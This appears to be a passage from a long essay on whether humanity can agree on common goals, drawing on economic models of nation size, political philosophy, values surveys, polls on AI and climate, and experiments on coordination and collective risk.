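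Preventing human extinction is an obvious candidate for a goal that everyone must share. Leibo and colleagues accept that it may matter more than any other goal, but argue that it does not remove the need to manage disagreement. Anyone who turns it into a plan has to decide what sacrifices are acceptable, who will make them and which parts of human life must survive. Some communities put sacred values above survival. If too few people accept these choices, or if each waits for others to move first, the plan never begins, which Leibo and colleagues call the *start-up problem*. If it does begin, everyone has a reason to leave the sacrifices to others. They conclude that a plan that treats differences in values as unimportant is unlikely to win lasting cooperation.

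Leibo and colleagues' reply shows that a shared aim is not enough, but some shared aim may still be necessary. They would spread power widely, watch for dangerous concentrations of it and punish rule-breakers. Punishment can work when both the offender and everyone else survive to learn from it. It is much less useful against a first offence that kills millions, and a community may be able to commit such an offence without dominating the others.

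### How large a union should be

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore analyzed the benefits and drawbacks of union in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). A large country can spread the cost of its government over many people, but its people also differ more in what they want, which a reviewer for the Independent Institute calls the "one size fits all" problem.

In the basic model, people live evenly spread along a line of length 1, and their place on it also represents their preferences. Each country covers one stretch of the line and has its government in the middle. A person at distance d from the government has the utility

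g(1 − ad) + y − t

where g is the value of a government that suits the person perfectly, a is the rate at which distance reduces this value, y is income and t is tax. Every government costs k to run, whatever the size of the country, and its people share the cost equally.

If there are N countries of equal size, the average person lives 1/(4N) from the government and so loses ga/(4N) through poor fit. With the world's population set to 1, each person pays kN in tax. The sum of this loss and the tax is lowest when N = √(ga/(4k)).

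Suppose g is 200, a is 0.5 and k is 1, so that ga is 100. The best number of countries is then √25, or 5.

| Countries | Average loss from poor fit | Tax per person | Average total cost | Total cost for a person on a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 51 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 7 | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 20 | 21.3 | 22.5 |

A single world government is cheap to run but suits most people badly, while twenty governments suit people well but cost too much. With these numbers, one government would be better than two only if each cost more than 12.5 to run.

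People do not necessarily settle on the best number of countries. Those near a border pay the same tax as those near the capital but get a government that suits them less, so they prefer smaller countries. If they can choose which country to join and majorities can vote to create new ones, the number tends towards √(ga/2k), which here is about 7. The people in the middle could prevent this by compensating those at the edges. Alesina and Spolaore found that without such payments, the world ends up with too many countries. They also found that democracy leads to secessions and that closer economic ties increase the number of countries. *Globalization and Political Geography* (Etro, 2003) uses a model in which countries also choose how much to spend and how open to be, and its results tend to support the bias towards too many countries.

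The analogy with humanity's common goals is weakest where one community's choices affect everyone. In the basic model, a government affects only its own people. Suppose instead that each country has an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing a pathogen that would cost every person 1,000. This adds about 10 to the average cost with one country, 20 with two and 49 with five, bringing the totals to about 36, 34 and 59. The best number of countries therefore falls from five to two. But if a single world government also had a 1 per cent chance of becoming an equally costly tyranny, its total would rise to about 46.

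Communities disagree about the future on several issues at once, and these disagreements may not fit on the basic model's single line. Nobody can leave humanity the way a dissatisfied region can leave its country. The basic model also leaves out war, which *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) later addressed.

### Agreements that stop short of a common goal

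Several philosophers and lawyers have looked for a position between a single goal and complete separation. To test their proposals on a hard case, suppose that a cheap laboratory technique lets any community make a pathogen that would spread round the world. Ninety-nine communities want to ban the pathogen, but the hundredth, D, wants to keep it as a deterrent against a stronger neighbour.

**Agreeing on what to avoid.** Communities may find it easier to agree on disasters than on ideals. A, B and C want different futures, but a severe pandemic could ruin all three. But D may fear a pandemic as much as anyone and still think the technique is its best protection. The others would have to defend D against its neighbour, offer it something in return (perhaps through a moral trade), or force it to comply. They would also need almost perfect obedience from one another. If each of the hundred communities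 had an independent 99 per cent chance of obeying the ban, the chance that they all obeyed would be only 37 per cent.

**Overlapping consensus.** In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a democracy could be stable even if its citizens held different religions and moral views. They could all accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own view. A believer might support religious freedom because faith must be sincere, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it. If communities each supported a ban on the pathogen for reasons drawn from their own views, a shift in power would be less likely to end it, which would ease Fearon's commitment problem. But Rawls expected agreement only among people willing to cooperate on fair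 terms. If D is unwilling, the consensus would justify the others in restraining D but wouldn't enable them to do it. Rawls later extended his theory to relations between peoples, and he followed Kant in rejecting a world government.

**Incompletely theorized agreements.** The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in the 1990s that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on why. Communities could agree to ban the pathogen in the same way. One might regard the technique as an offence against God, another might think its risks outweigh its benefits, and a third might fear its rivals. This requires less agreement than Rawls's approach, because the communities need not share any principles. The agreement could fail when someone invents a slightly different technique, since the religious community might want to ban it and the community that weighs risks might not. D is a more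 basic problem because it rejects the ban itself.

**A framework for many utopias.** Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single society would be best for everyone. He imagined a framework in which people could found communities of almost any kind, join those that would accept them, and leave. A community could be strict or even illiberal toward its members, but it could not force outsiders to live its way. A minimal state would protect people against force, theft and fraud. Nozick also thought that a state could forbid some very risky activities if it compensated anyone the ban disadvantaged. The state could therefore ban D's technique and compensate D, for instance by guaranteeing its safety. But to enforce the ban, it would need the right to inspect D's laboratories and enough force to overcome D's resistance.

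How much power this takes depends on the technology. If making the pathogen required a plant the size of an oil refinery, a few states with satellites might be able to find it and jointly pressure D. If one room were enough, inspectors would need access to every building in every community, and whoever commanded them would have much of the power of a singleton. A vaccine against any such pathogen would give the defensive advantage that Assadi describes, and the other communities could then let D keep its technique.

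## Surveys: how far people's values and hopes differ

A ban is much easier to arrange when 99 in 100 communities support it than when half oppose it. Surveys of what people value and want are the most direct way to find out which case is closer to humanity's position.

### Values that have moved apart

Researchers for the World Values Survey have interviewed samples of adults in rounds since 1981. By 2022, 76 countries had taken part at least twice, and 406,185 people in those countries had been interviewed. All seven rounds included the same 40 questions about values, such as whether divorce can be justified and which qualities children should learn. To compare countries, one can put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, work out each country's average, and measure how widely the averages vary. If this spread grows over time, the countries' values are diverging.

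The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about whether people may live as they choose or should do as their group expects, which covered homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion and obedience in children. Between the first round and the last, the spread rose by 141 per cent for homosexuality and 42 per cent for obedience. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent in their country's first survey to 18 per cent in the latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 per cent to 49 per cent.

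The main gap is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and wealth alone does not explain it. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Countries in the same region, however, have grown more alike.

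Forty years of growing trade, travel and shared media have therefore not brought the moral convergence that some philosophers hope for, although those philosophers had in mind people who reflect carefully under good conditions. Averaged over all 40 questions, however, the spread grew by only about 0.004 a round, and the pace has slowed. Some of the growth might come from new countries joining the survey, but the 33 countries with data from all three decades also had more distinctive values in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s.

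Countries disagree more about private life than about shared dangers. Two countries that disagree about divorce can still agree to limit global warming. They would find it harder to agree on a goal that involves how people should live, such as a common rule on how far parents may choose their children's genes.

### Shared morals, and disagreement at home

There is also evidence that people everywhere share much of their morality. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people in every culture will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting prior possession. They used anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, from more than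 600 sources (Quartz, *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*). Where these accounts recorded a moral judgement of one of the seven behaviours, it was almost always favourable, and Curry concluded that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code".

This claim goes further than the evidence, because an account can show that a society praises both bravery and deference without showing which comes first when they clash. Some people in both Australia and Pakistan want children to be obedient, but the two countries differ in how much obedience matters compared with other qualities. People can share a list of values but weigh them differently, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

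Several of the seven behaviours also favour insiders. In the Kiel Institute's *Spreading Care for a World Without Borders*, the economist Dennis Snower observes that people in warring countries are kind to their own families, and that a revenge killer may believe he is acting fairly. Snower concludes that humanity already has universal values and needs to widen the groups to which people apply them. He offers an argument rather than data, but it exposes a weakness in any appeal to common morals. If both towns on the river teach their children to stand by their own town, this shared value will worsen the quarrel over the dam.

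National averages also hide disagreement within countries. In a room with equal numbers of Australians and Pakistanis who answered as their countries did in the latest surveys, 33.5 per cent would name obedience. For a yes-or-no question, the *variance*, a standard measure of how much people differ, is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. It is 0.15 for the Australians and 0.25 for the Pakistanis, an average of 0.20, and 0.22 for the whole room. So about nine tenths of the variation is within the two countries and a tenth is between them. The part between them was about half of 1 per cent in the first surveys, before the two countries' averages moved far apart.

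In 2011, the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz also found that, on most values, people in many countries differed from their compatriots far more than countries differed from one another. According to the World Values Survey, disagreement has risen within some countries and fallen within others, with no general trend. Countries whose people agree most with one another, such as Sweden and Ghana, tend to differ most from the rest of the world. A government that defends its nation's values abroad may therefore speak for nearly all of its people or for little more than half.

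### What people want for the future

Few surveys ask about goals for humanity as a whole, but the physicist Max Tegmark wrote one to accompany his book on AI. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked people whether they wanted superintelligent AI, who should control it, what a future civilisation should strive for, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. They could also choose among twelve possible futures. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, put the survey on its website, and 14,866 people had answered by August 2017. These volunteers probably thought about the distant future much more than most people do. A random sample of one thousand people would be a better guide to what humanity wants than any number of such volunteers.

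Support for a world government depends on what kind people have in mind. In a study published in 2024, Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli described different kinds of world government to different people in 17 countries. Support was higher for a democratic one that would deal only with global problems. People who back such a body may therefore be endorsing something much weaker than a singleton that could override their own state on any matter.

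There is much more evidence on AI. On 13–15 September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) for Politico. Respondents could choose to pause AI development to reduce the risks, since AI is already good enough, or to continue work on more powerful systems because of the large benefits. Depending on the country, 45 to 51 per cent chose the pause and 31 to 40 per cent chose to continue, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes this as a majority for a pause, but the margin of error was 2.2 points, so no country had a clear majority.

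In every country, more than half of respondents thought there was at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. They answered within days of a well-publicised warning from a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, so some of this alarm may fade. Digi24 reports that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind rivals if it meant developing AI more safely. Among Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44 per cent favoured a pause and 40 per cent opposed it, but nearly half thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Some voters may want a pause only if everyone else pauses too, which is the same collective action problem as in the example of the towns.

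The wording of the question also matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and nearly three quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for such controls. A pause "until safety is proven" is also easier to support than a pause on the grounds that AI is "good enough", since people who want better AI can still agree to wait for proof of safety.

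People outside the West are more positive about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Western countries were among the most worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported at almost the same time that a Pew Research Center survey, also in 37 countries, found pessimism about jobs and inequality. Both results can be right, because a person may expect AI to make daily life easier and still expect it to put people out of work.

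The FII Institute, which belongs to a Saudi investment forum, surveyed more than 61,000 people in 32 countries. In richer countries, 70 per cent rejected the idea that AI would create more good jobs than it destroyed, compared with 43 per cent in the Global South. Yet 85 per cent of all respondents wanted a global framework of rules for AI, according to The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026).

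It is easy to support "a global framework" when nobody has said who will write it or what it will forbid. When Fox News (2026) asked American voters in May to choose, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose acting alone. The United States cannot represent all 32 countries, but its split suggests that some of the worldwide consensus would disappear if people had to give up some control.

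### How people misjudge one another

Surveys about climate change provide the most direct support for Gubrud's view that people are divided mainly because they fail to understand one another. In 2021 and 2022 the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk added questions to the Gallup World Poll in 125 countries. According to IZA's *Broad majority of global population supports climate action*, interviewers spoke to 129,902 people, about 1,000 in most countries, by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones. They asked people whether they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and then what share of their compatriots they thought would do the same.

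Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) reports that 69 per cent of people worldwide said they would give money to fight climate change, but on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey* reports that people guessed too low in all 125 countries. Andre and colleagues told Evans (2024) in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’* that a majority was willing to give in 114 countries, yet in 110 most people thought that fewer than half of their compatriots were.

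Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, a shared mistake about what other people think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, had already found it in the United States. Major climate policies had the support of 66 to 80 per cent of people, but the average guess was that 37 to 43 per cent supported them.

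Andre and colleagues asked people about their compatriots, so their figures do not show that nations misunderstand each other. Smaller studies examine divisions closer to those Gubrud had in mind. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* compared 467 Irish farmers with 1,200 other people, and the non-farmers underestimated the farmers' worry about the climate and willingness to act. People involved in international negotiations make a similar error. Oxford researchers asked 191 people at the United Nations Environment Assembly, including at least 24 active negotiators, what share of the world's population would say they would give 1 per cent of their income. Their average guess was 37 per cent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds* (2025).

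Andre and colleagues think these mistakes do harm, because people contribute more to a common good when they expect others to contribute. If so, publishing the true figures might be a cheap way to get more action. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five experiments in which Kevin Tiede and colleagues at the University of Erfurt tested this with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In the first, 37 per cent of participants said they were willing to give 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but 4 per cent did so when given the chance. Participants slightly underestimated how many would say they were willing, guessing 34 per cent, and greatly overestimated how many would donate, guessing 23 per cent.

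*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* attributes both errors to people's general tendency to underestimate large proportions and overestimate small ones. Suppose that people start from an expectation of 32 per cent and move only a third of the way towards the truth. They would guess 23 per cent when the truth is 4, and 34 per cent when it is 37, as Tiede's participants did. Some rule of this kind will fit any two numbers, but this one also predicts a guess of 44 per cent for Andre and colleagues' 69 per cent, very close to the 43 that people guessed. It does less well for the United Nations delegates and for the policies that Sparkman and colleagues studied, where it predicts guesses of 43 to 48 per cent. So people may also be somewhat pessimistic about others, beyond this ordinary error.

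In two of the experiments, some participants learned that 68 per cent of people were willing to give. This made them more willing to say that they would give too, but had no obvious effect on what they gave. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, tried something similar in 11 countries. Participants underestimated the share of people who held pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from about 8 percentage points in Indonesia to 21 in Brazil. Telling them the true figures had little effect, though it may have made them slightly more willing to voice their own opinion.

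One message from a researcher is a weak test of better communication. Tiede said that people might give more if they had longer to decide and could choose the charity. A psychologist who was not involved told Milligan that people may need to hear about a norm many times, or see others living by it, before they change. Even so, these results count against the stronger part of Gubrud's claim. People misjudge one another almost everywhere and by a wide margin, but the correction that researchers have tried did not lead them to give more. People deciding whether to contribute also have good reason to care more about what others do than about what they say, and the public already overestimates what others do. Learning that only 4 per cent had given might discourage people from contributing.

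Explaining the policies themselves may work better. According to Our World in Data, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them videos about climate change. A video about how particular policies work raised support for them more than one about the damage from warming, and showing both raised it most. This supports Gubrud's view, since people who understood a proposal better were more likely to accept it. But support also depended on whether people thought that they, or the poor, would lose money, and a clear explanation will not win over someone who really would lose money.

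### From answers to decisions

The gap between the 37 per cent who promised and the 4 per cent who gave is a reason for caution about every other figure here. People can tell an interviewer that they want a safer climate, slower AI development and cheaper energy without having to choose among them. Their answers change when the question includes a trade-off. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that majorities in all 11 countries surveyed in 2024 wanted an independent authority to regulate AI. But demand for strict rules on AI at work fell sharply when people considered a case in which AI created new jobs as well as destroying old ones. They were willing to accept less control over AI in exchange for jobs.

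Comparisons between countries are also difficult because the same words may not mean the same thing to everyone. Andre and colleagues used professional translators and tested the questions extensively, which reduces the problem, but even a perfect translation does not make people apply the same standard. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues showed this in 2004 with a question about how much say people had in their government. People in China claimed more say than people in Mexico. The researchers also had both groups rate the same fictional characters, and once they allowed for how generously each group judged them, the order reversed. Some differences in the World Values Survey could likewise come from how people use a scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". Such differences in scale use would explain a steady gap between two countries better than a growing one,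 unless the way people use the scale has also changed.

Governments do not always do what most people want. In more than half of the countries that Andre and colleagues studied, over 90 per cent of people wanted their government to do more about global warming. But voters choose between parties on many issues at once, so a politician can safely disappoint a large majority on a question that few of them will vote on. Half of the people in the FII Institute's survey named the cost of living as their main concern. Trump rejected new limits on AI even though his own voters leaned slightly towards a pause. Surveys count each person once, whereas the communities that bargain over global goals have very unequal power. A company that builds advanced AI, for example, answers first to its owners, hardly any of whom would appear in a random sample of the public.

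## Experiments on cooperation between people with different interests

Survey respondents can give generous answers without giving up any money, so experimenters pay people according to what they choose. They can also change one condition, such as the size of a danger or the rule for making a decision, and see whether people cooperate more or less. Obstacles to cooperation are therefore easier to tell apart in an experiment than in a stalled treaty.

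### One dollar in a hundred

People who want to meet but cannot talk often succeed by going to the most obvious place. Someone who had to find a stranger in New York might try Grand Central Station. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a *focal point*, and it lets people solve some coordination problems without communicating.

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested how well people coordinate on an obvious choice when they want slightly different things. They asked people to imagine playing a game with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student. Each player would go to one of two Chicago skyscrapers, and both would win money only if they chose the same one. When a match was worth 100 dollars to each player, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the famous Sears Tower. In another version, a match at one building gave the first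 player 100 dollars and the second 101, and a match at the other building reversed these sums. Only 60 per cent of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower. Two randomly chosen participants would have met 82 per cent of the time in the first version and about half the time in the second.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested whether people coordinate better when more money is at stake. They paired up 288 students at the University of East Anglia, and each student chose once between a piece of paper marked A and one marked B. A was meant to be the focal point because it is the first letter of the alphabet. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen players in each version would pick the same letter.

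| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 75% (£0.50 each) | 72% (£5 each) | 96% (£15 each) |
| Unequal rewards | 50% (£0.50 and £0.60) | 50% (£5 and £6) | 50% (£15 and £18) |

Higher stakes helped players match only when the rewards were equal. With unequal rewards, players matched no more often than if they had tossed coins. Their matching rate was also almost exactly what game theory predicts for the equilibrium in which both players leave their choice to chance. If everyone in the last version had chosen A, each player would have won at least £15, but given the choices they made, players could expect only about £8 each.

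In the low-stakes version, 54 per cent of the players who would have earned more from B chose A, so the students were not simply insisting on their own favourites. Crawford and colleagues suggest that players try to guess how far ahead the other has thought. A player who expects the other to insist will give way, but if both give way, their choices will not match. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal rewards make people stop thinking as a team, so they overlook the labels or doubt that the other player will rely on them.

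Even though the players all understood the game, a tiny conflict of interest was enough to break a convention they shared. But they could not talk, and one message might have settled the matter, so these results also show how much a conflict can hinder coordination without communication. Penczynski and colleagues (2021) found that players matched more often when the game made their common interest more obvious, though the conflict still reduced matching somewhat.

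Focal points still matter when people can talk to each other. The American Economic Association describes an experiment in which pairs of players had 90 seconds to agree on who would get which of several disks. In many pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disk until one backed down just before time ran out. In one uneven version, the player on the left earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches, although the position gave only a psychological advantage. An obvious solution can therefore help people agree while favouring one of them.

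### Saving for a shared danger

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed to resemble the problem of preventing dangerous climate change. Six players each start with 40 euros and give 0, 2 or 4 euros to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 euros by the end, everyone keeps what they have left, and the experimenters spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it falls short, a simulated catastrophe may wipe out everyone's remaining money. Milinski and colleagues set the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent for some groups, 50 per cent for others and 10 per cent for the rest.

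A player who gives a fair share of 20 euros keeps another 20 if the group reaches its target. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of 4 euros when the risk of loss is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 50 per cent and 36 when it is 10 per cent. Players who care only about their own winnings therefore have a clear reason to reach the target only when the risk is 90 per cent. Groups gave more when the risk was higher, but even at 90 per cent only about half of them succeeded. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst possible result because the players gave up money without removing the risk.

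At the highest risk, everyone wants the group to succeed, but each player would like to give less than the others. If one player gives nothing, the other five can still reach the target by giving 24 euros each. They would each keep 16, which is much better than the 4 they could expect if the group failed. So each player has a reason to wait and see whether the others will make up the difference, even though the game lasts only ten rounds. The towns faced a similar problem when each wanted the dam at its own end of the valley.

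Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) made some players richer than others and let some groups exchange non-binding pledges. Inequality reduced a group's chance of success, while pledges improved it. In the successful groups, rich players tended to show early that they would carry more of the burden, and the gap between rich and poor shrank during the game.

Unequal wealth also makes it unclear what a fair share is. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a version in which the six players started with 20, 30, 40, 40, 50 and 60 euros. If each gives 20 euros, the poorest player loses everything and the richest loses a third. If each gives half, the richest pays three times as much as the poorest. Both rules raise 120 euros, so a group can agree on its goal and still disagree about how to share the cost. When people played the game,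 the burden fell unfairly, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that the poor contributed more than their share.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups in this kind of game did better when players could tell each other how they felt and how they thought the game was going, even when the players came from different cultures. The messages worked mainly by encouraging the more generous players to keep giving after the group had fallen behind, and had no effect on players who were determined to let others pay. This differs from Gubrud's hope that better communication would bring opponents together.

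### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they had to raise, whereas governments do not know how much warming would set off a catastrophe. In experiments published in 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that people who knew the threshold usually managed to avoid disaster, but cooperation collapsed when players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere in a wide range. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did much less harm.

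*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a version of the game with 240 participants in groups of six. Each participant started with 40 dollars. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars.

Suppose the other five players have each given 20 dollars, and the sixth has to decide whether to give 18, 20 or 22. The table shows what the sixth player would take home on average. In the second and third rows, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. These ranges are only illustrations.

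| Where the threshold lies | Gives $18 | Gives $20 | Gives $22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $2.20 | $20.00 | $18.00 |
| Between $114 and $126 | $8.80 | $11.00 | $12.60 |
| Between $0 and $240 | $11.94 | $11.00 | $10.04 |

When the threshold is known, a player who keeps back $2 brings disaster on everyone, including himself. With the wide range, keeping back $2 raises the chance of disaster by less than 1 percentage point, so he gains by doing it. The same is true for the other players, and each keeps gaining by giving less until everyone gives only $2 in the whole game. Each then expects to take home about $5.50, half of what they would get if they all gave $20. Uncertainty about the threshold turns a game in which players mainly need to reassure one another into a collective action problem.

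With the narrow range, by contrast, each 2 dollars given lowers the chance of disaster by almost 17 percentage points, so players gain by giving more until the fund reaches 126 dollars and they are safe. The result therefore depends on how wide the range is. In their second study (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width and found a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided disaster, and wide ones, where they almost never did.

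Talking does not easily solve this problem, because the players can understand each other perfectly and still all lack the same fact. Agreeing on a target does not solve it either, because a group can declare that it will raise 120 dollars while everyone knows that falling one dollar short has no special consequence. Better science might help more than better diplomacy, but only if it narrows the range enough to cross the dividing line. That line depends on how much each player stands to lose and how much it costs to help, so scientists cannot know in advance how precise they need to be.

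### Leaving something for the next group

When players in these games fail to cooperate, they suffer for it themselves. But people who use up a resource today may never meet the future people who will go without it, and who cannot reward or punish them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues built this situation into a game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). According to Evonomics, the players were short-term workers hired through Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk.

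Each generation was a group of five players who shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If they took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow. Selfish players would take the full 20, since they lost nothing if the pool did not refill.

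In the first version, each player decided alone how much to take, and 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But in most groups a minority of players used up the pool. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only 4 still had a pool for it. Two had one for the third generation, and none had one for the fourth.

In the second version, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median amount. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Hauser and colleagues say this happened because a majority could now restrain a selfish minority, and because people who were willing to hold back no longer had to worry that others would take advantage of them. The share who chose 10 or less rose to 88 per cent.

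A simplified calculation gives a rough idea of how much each reason matters. Suppose cooperators always take 10 and everyone else takes 20. If players decide alone, the pool survives only if all five cooperate. With 68 per cent cooperators, the chance of this is about 15 per cent. Under median voting, three cooperators are enough, so the same share of cooperators raises the chance to 81 per cent. Increasing that share to 88 per cent raises it to almost 99 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the rule, and the rest from the change in people's choices.

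Voting remained fairly effective when Hauser and colleagues made future generations less likely to exist or reduced the amount that players could safely take. Later experimenters found that voting also helped when players did not know exactly where the tipping point was. Barrett and Dannenberg's result was different, but their players could free ride on one another, which a binding vote prevents.

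Voting worked much less well when it bound only some of the players. In a third version, three players had to follow the median of their own votes, while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate 10,000 pools over 15 generations. Full voting sustained 84 per cent of the pools, and partial voting only 1.5 per cent. The researchers compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that did not bind every major polluter.

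This game suits voting unusually well. The options lay along a single line from 0 to 20, so the votes could not form a cycle, and every player had the same amount to gain from overuse. Most players also wanted to leave something for the future. A selfish majority would have used the same rule to empty the pool at once. In data from 128 countries, Hauser and colleagues also found that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, after allowing for income, inequality and several other differences. This fits their theory, but other features of democratic countries could explain it.

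The players also had to accept the result of the vote. Communities that negotiate a global goal can usually reject the outcome, and those that gain most from overuse have the most reason to do so.

### Mixed neighbourhoods in Kampala

The players in these laboratory games were mostly strangers with no history of division between them. Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007), in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, studied people from different communities. Earlier research had found that ethnically mixed places tend to have worse schools, water supplies and other shared services. To find out why, the researchers drew a random sample of 300 people from a poor, very mixed area of Kampala, the capital of Uganda, and tested several explanations in turn.

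Ethnic groups might fail to agree on public services because they want different ones. Habyarimana and colleagues asked people whether security, drainage or rubbish collection should come first, and how the community should provide these services. People disagreed a great deal, but ethnic groups did not differ systematically. However, the questions covered issues that mattered to everyone in the area, not more divisive ones such as the language used in schools.

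One experiment tested whether people care less about those outside their own group. Each player divided 1,000 Ugandan shillings, roughly a day's average income, between themselves and two people whose pictures they could see. The recipients did not know who the giver was. On average, players kept 540 shillings and gave each recipient 230. They gave no more to members of their own group than to others.

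**Difficulty in working together.** Pairs of players had to solve a jigsaw puzzle by talking over a low screen that hid each player's pieces from the other. Pairs from the same ethnic group succeeded 48 per cent of the time and mixed pairs 38 per cent, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Mixed pairs did just as well in a second game, in which one player explained to another how to open a combination lock. Of the possible obstacles to cooperation, these games come closest to testing failed communication, and there was little sign of it. However, only 20 of the 344 pairs in the puzzle game had no language in common, so the results are little guide to how people cooperate when they cannot speak to each other.

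People might be better able to punish members of their own group who let others down, because they can find them more easily. Habyarimana and colleagues gave 148 players the name, photograph and parish of a stranger and offered them up to 20,000 shillings, more than half a month's average income, to find that person within a day. Players found 43 per cent of the strangers from their own group and 28 per cent of those from other groups. This is weak evidence that ethnic groups form networks in which people are easier to find.

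The clearest result came when Habyarimana and colleagues repeated the money-sharing game and let the recipients see the giver. The most selfish players, about 40 per cent of the sample, gave 23 to 52 shillings more to members of their own group than to others, depending on how the researchers defined a group. These players had shown no favouritism when nobody could see them. This suggests that they were following a rule about how to treat their own group and expected trouble if they broke it.

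In another game, two players each chose whether to put 1,000 shillings into a joint project. The project grew by half and the players split the result equally, so each gained 500 if both contributed, but either could earn more by keeping the money. Overall, 56 per cent contributed, and people were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute when paired with someone from their own group. When Habyarimana and colleagues added a third player who could pay 500 shillings to take away another player's earnings, contributions rose to 62 per cent and the difference between same-group and mixed pairs disappeared.

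Habyarimana and colleagues had not predicted that the difference would disappear. One possible explanation is that a visible enforcer gets everyone to cooperate, whereas shared norms otherwise do so only within a group. If so, mixed communities may need rules that apply to all groups more than they need separation. By contrast, in Alesina and Spolaore's model of how large countries should be, the drawback of a large union is that people's preferences differ.

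These results fit failed collective action better than failed communication or conflicting interests. But Habyarimana and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, that people contribute when they expect their partner to, and expect this more from their own group. If so, learning that outsiders are just as willing to contribute would help, which is closer to Gubrud's view. Habyarimana and colleagues also studied an area they had picked because it was diverse and had poor services. Later researchers have disputed whether diverse places generally provide fewer public goods.

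### What happened when eBay improved its translations

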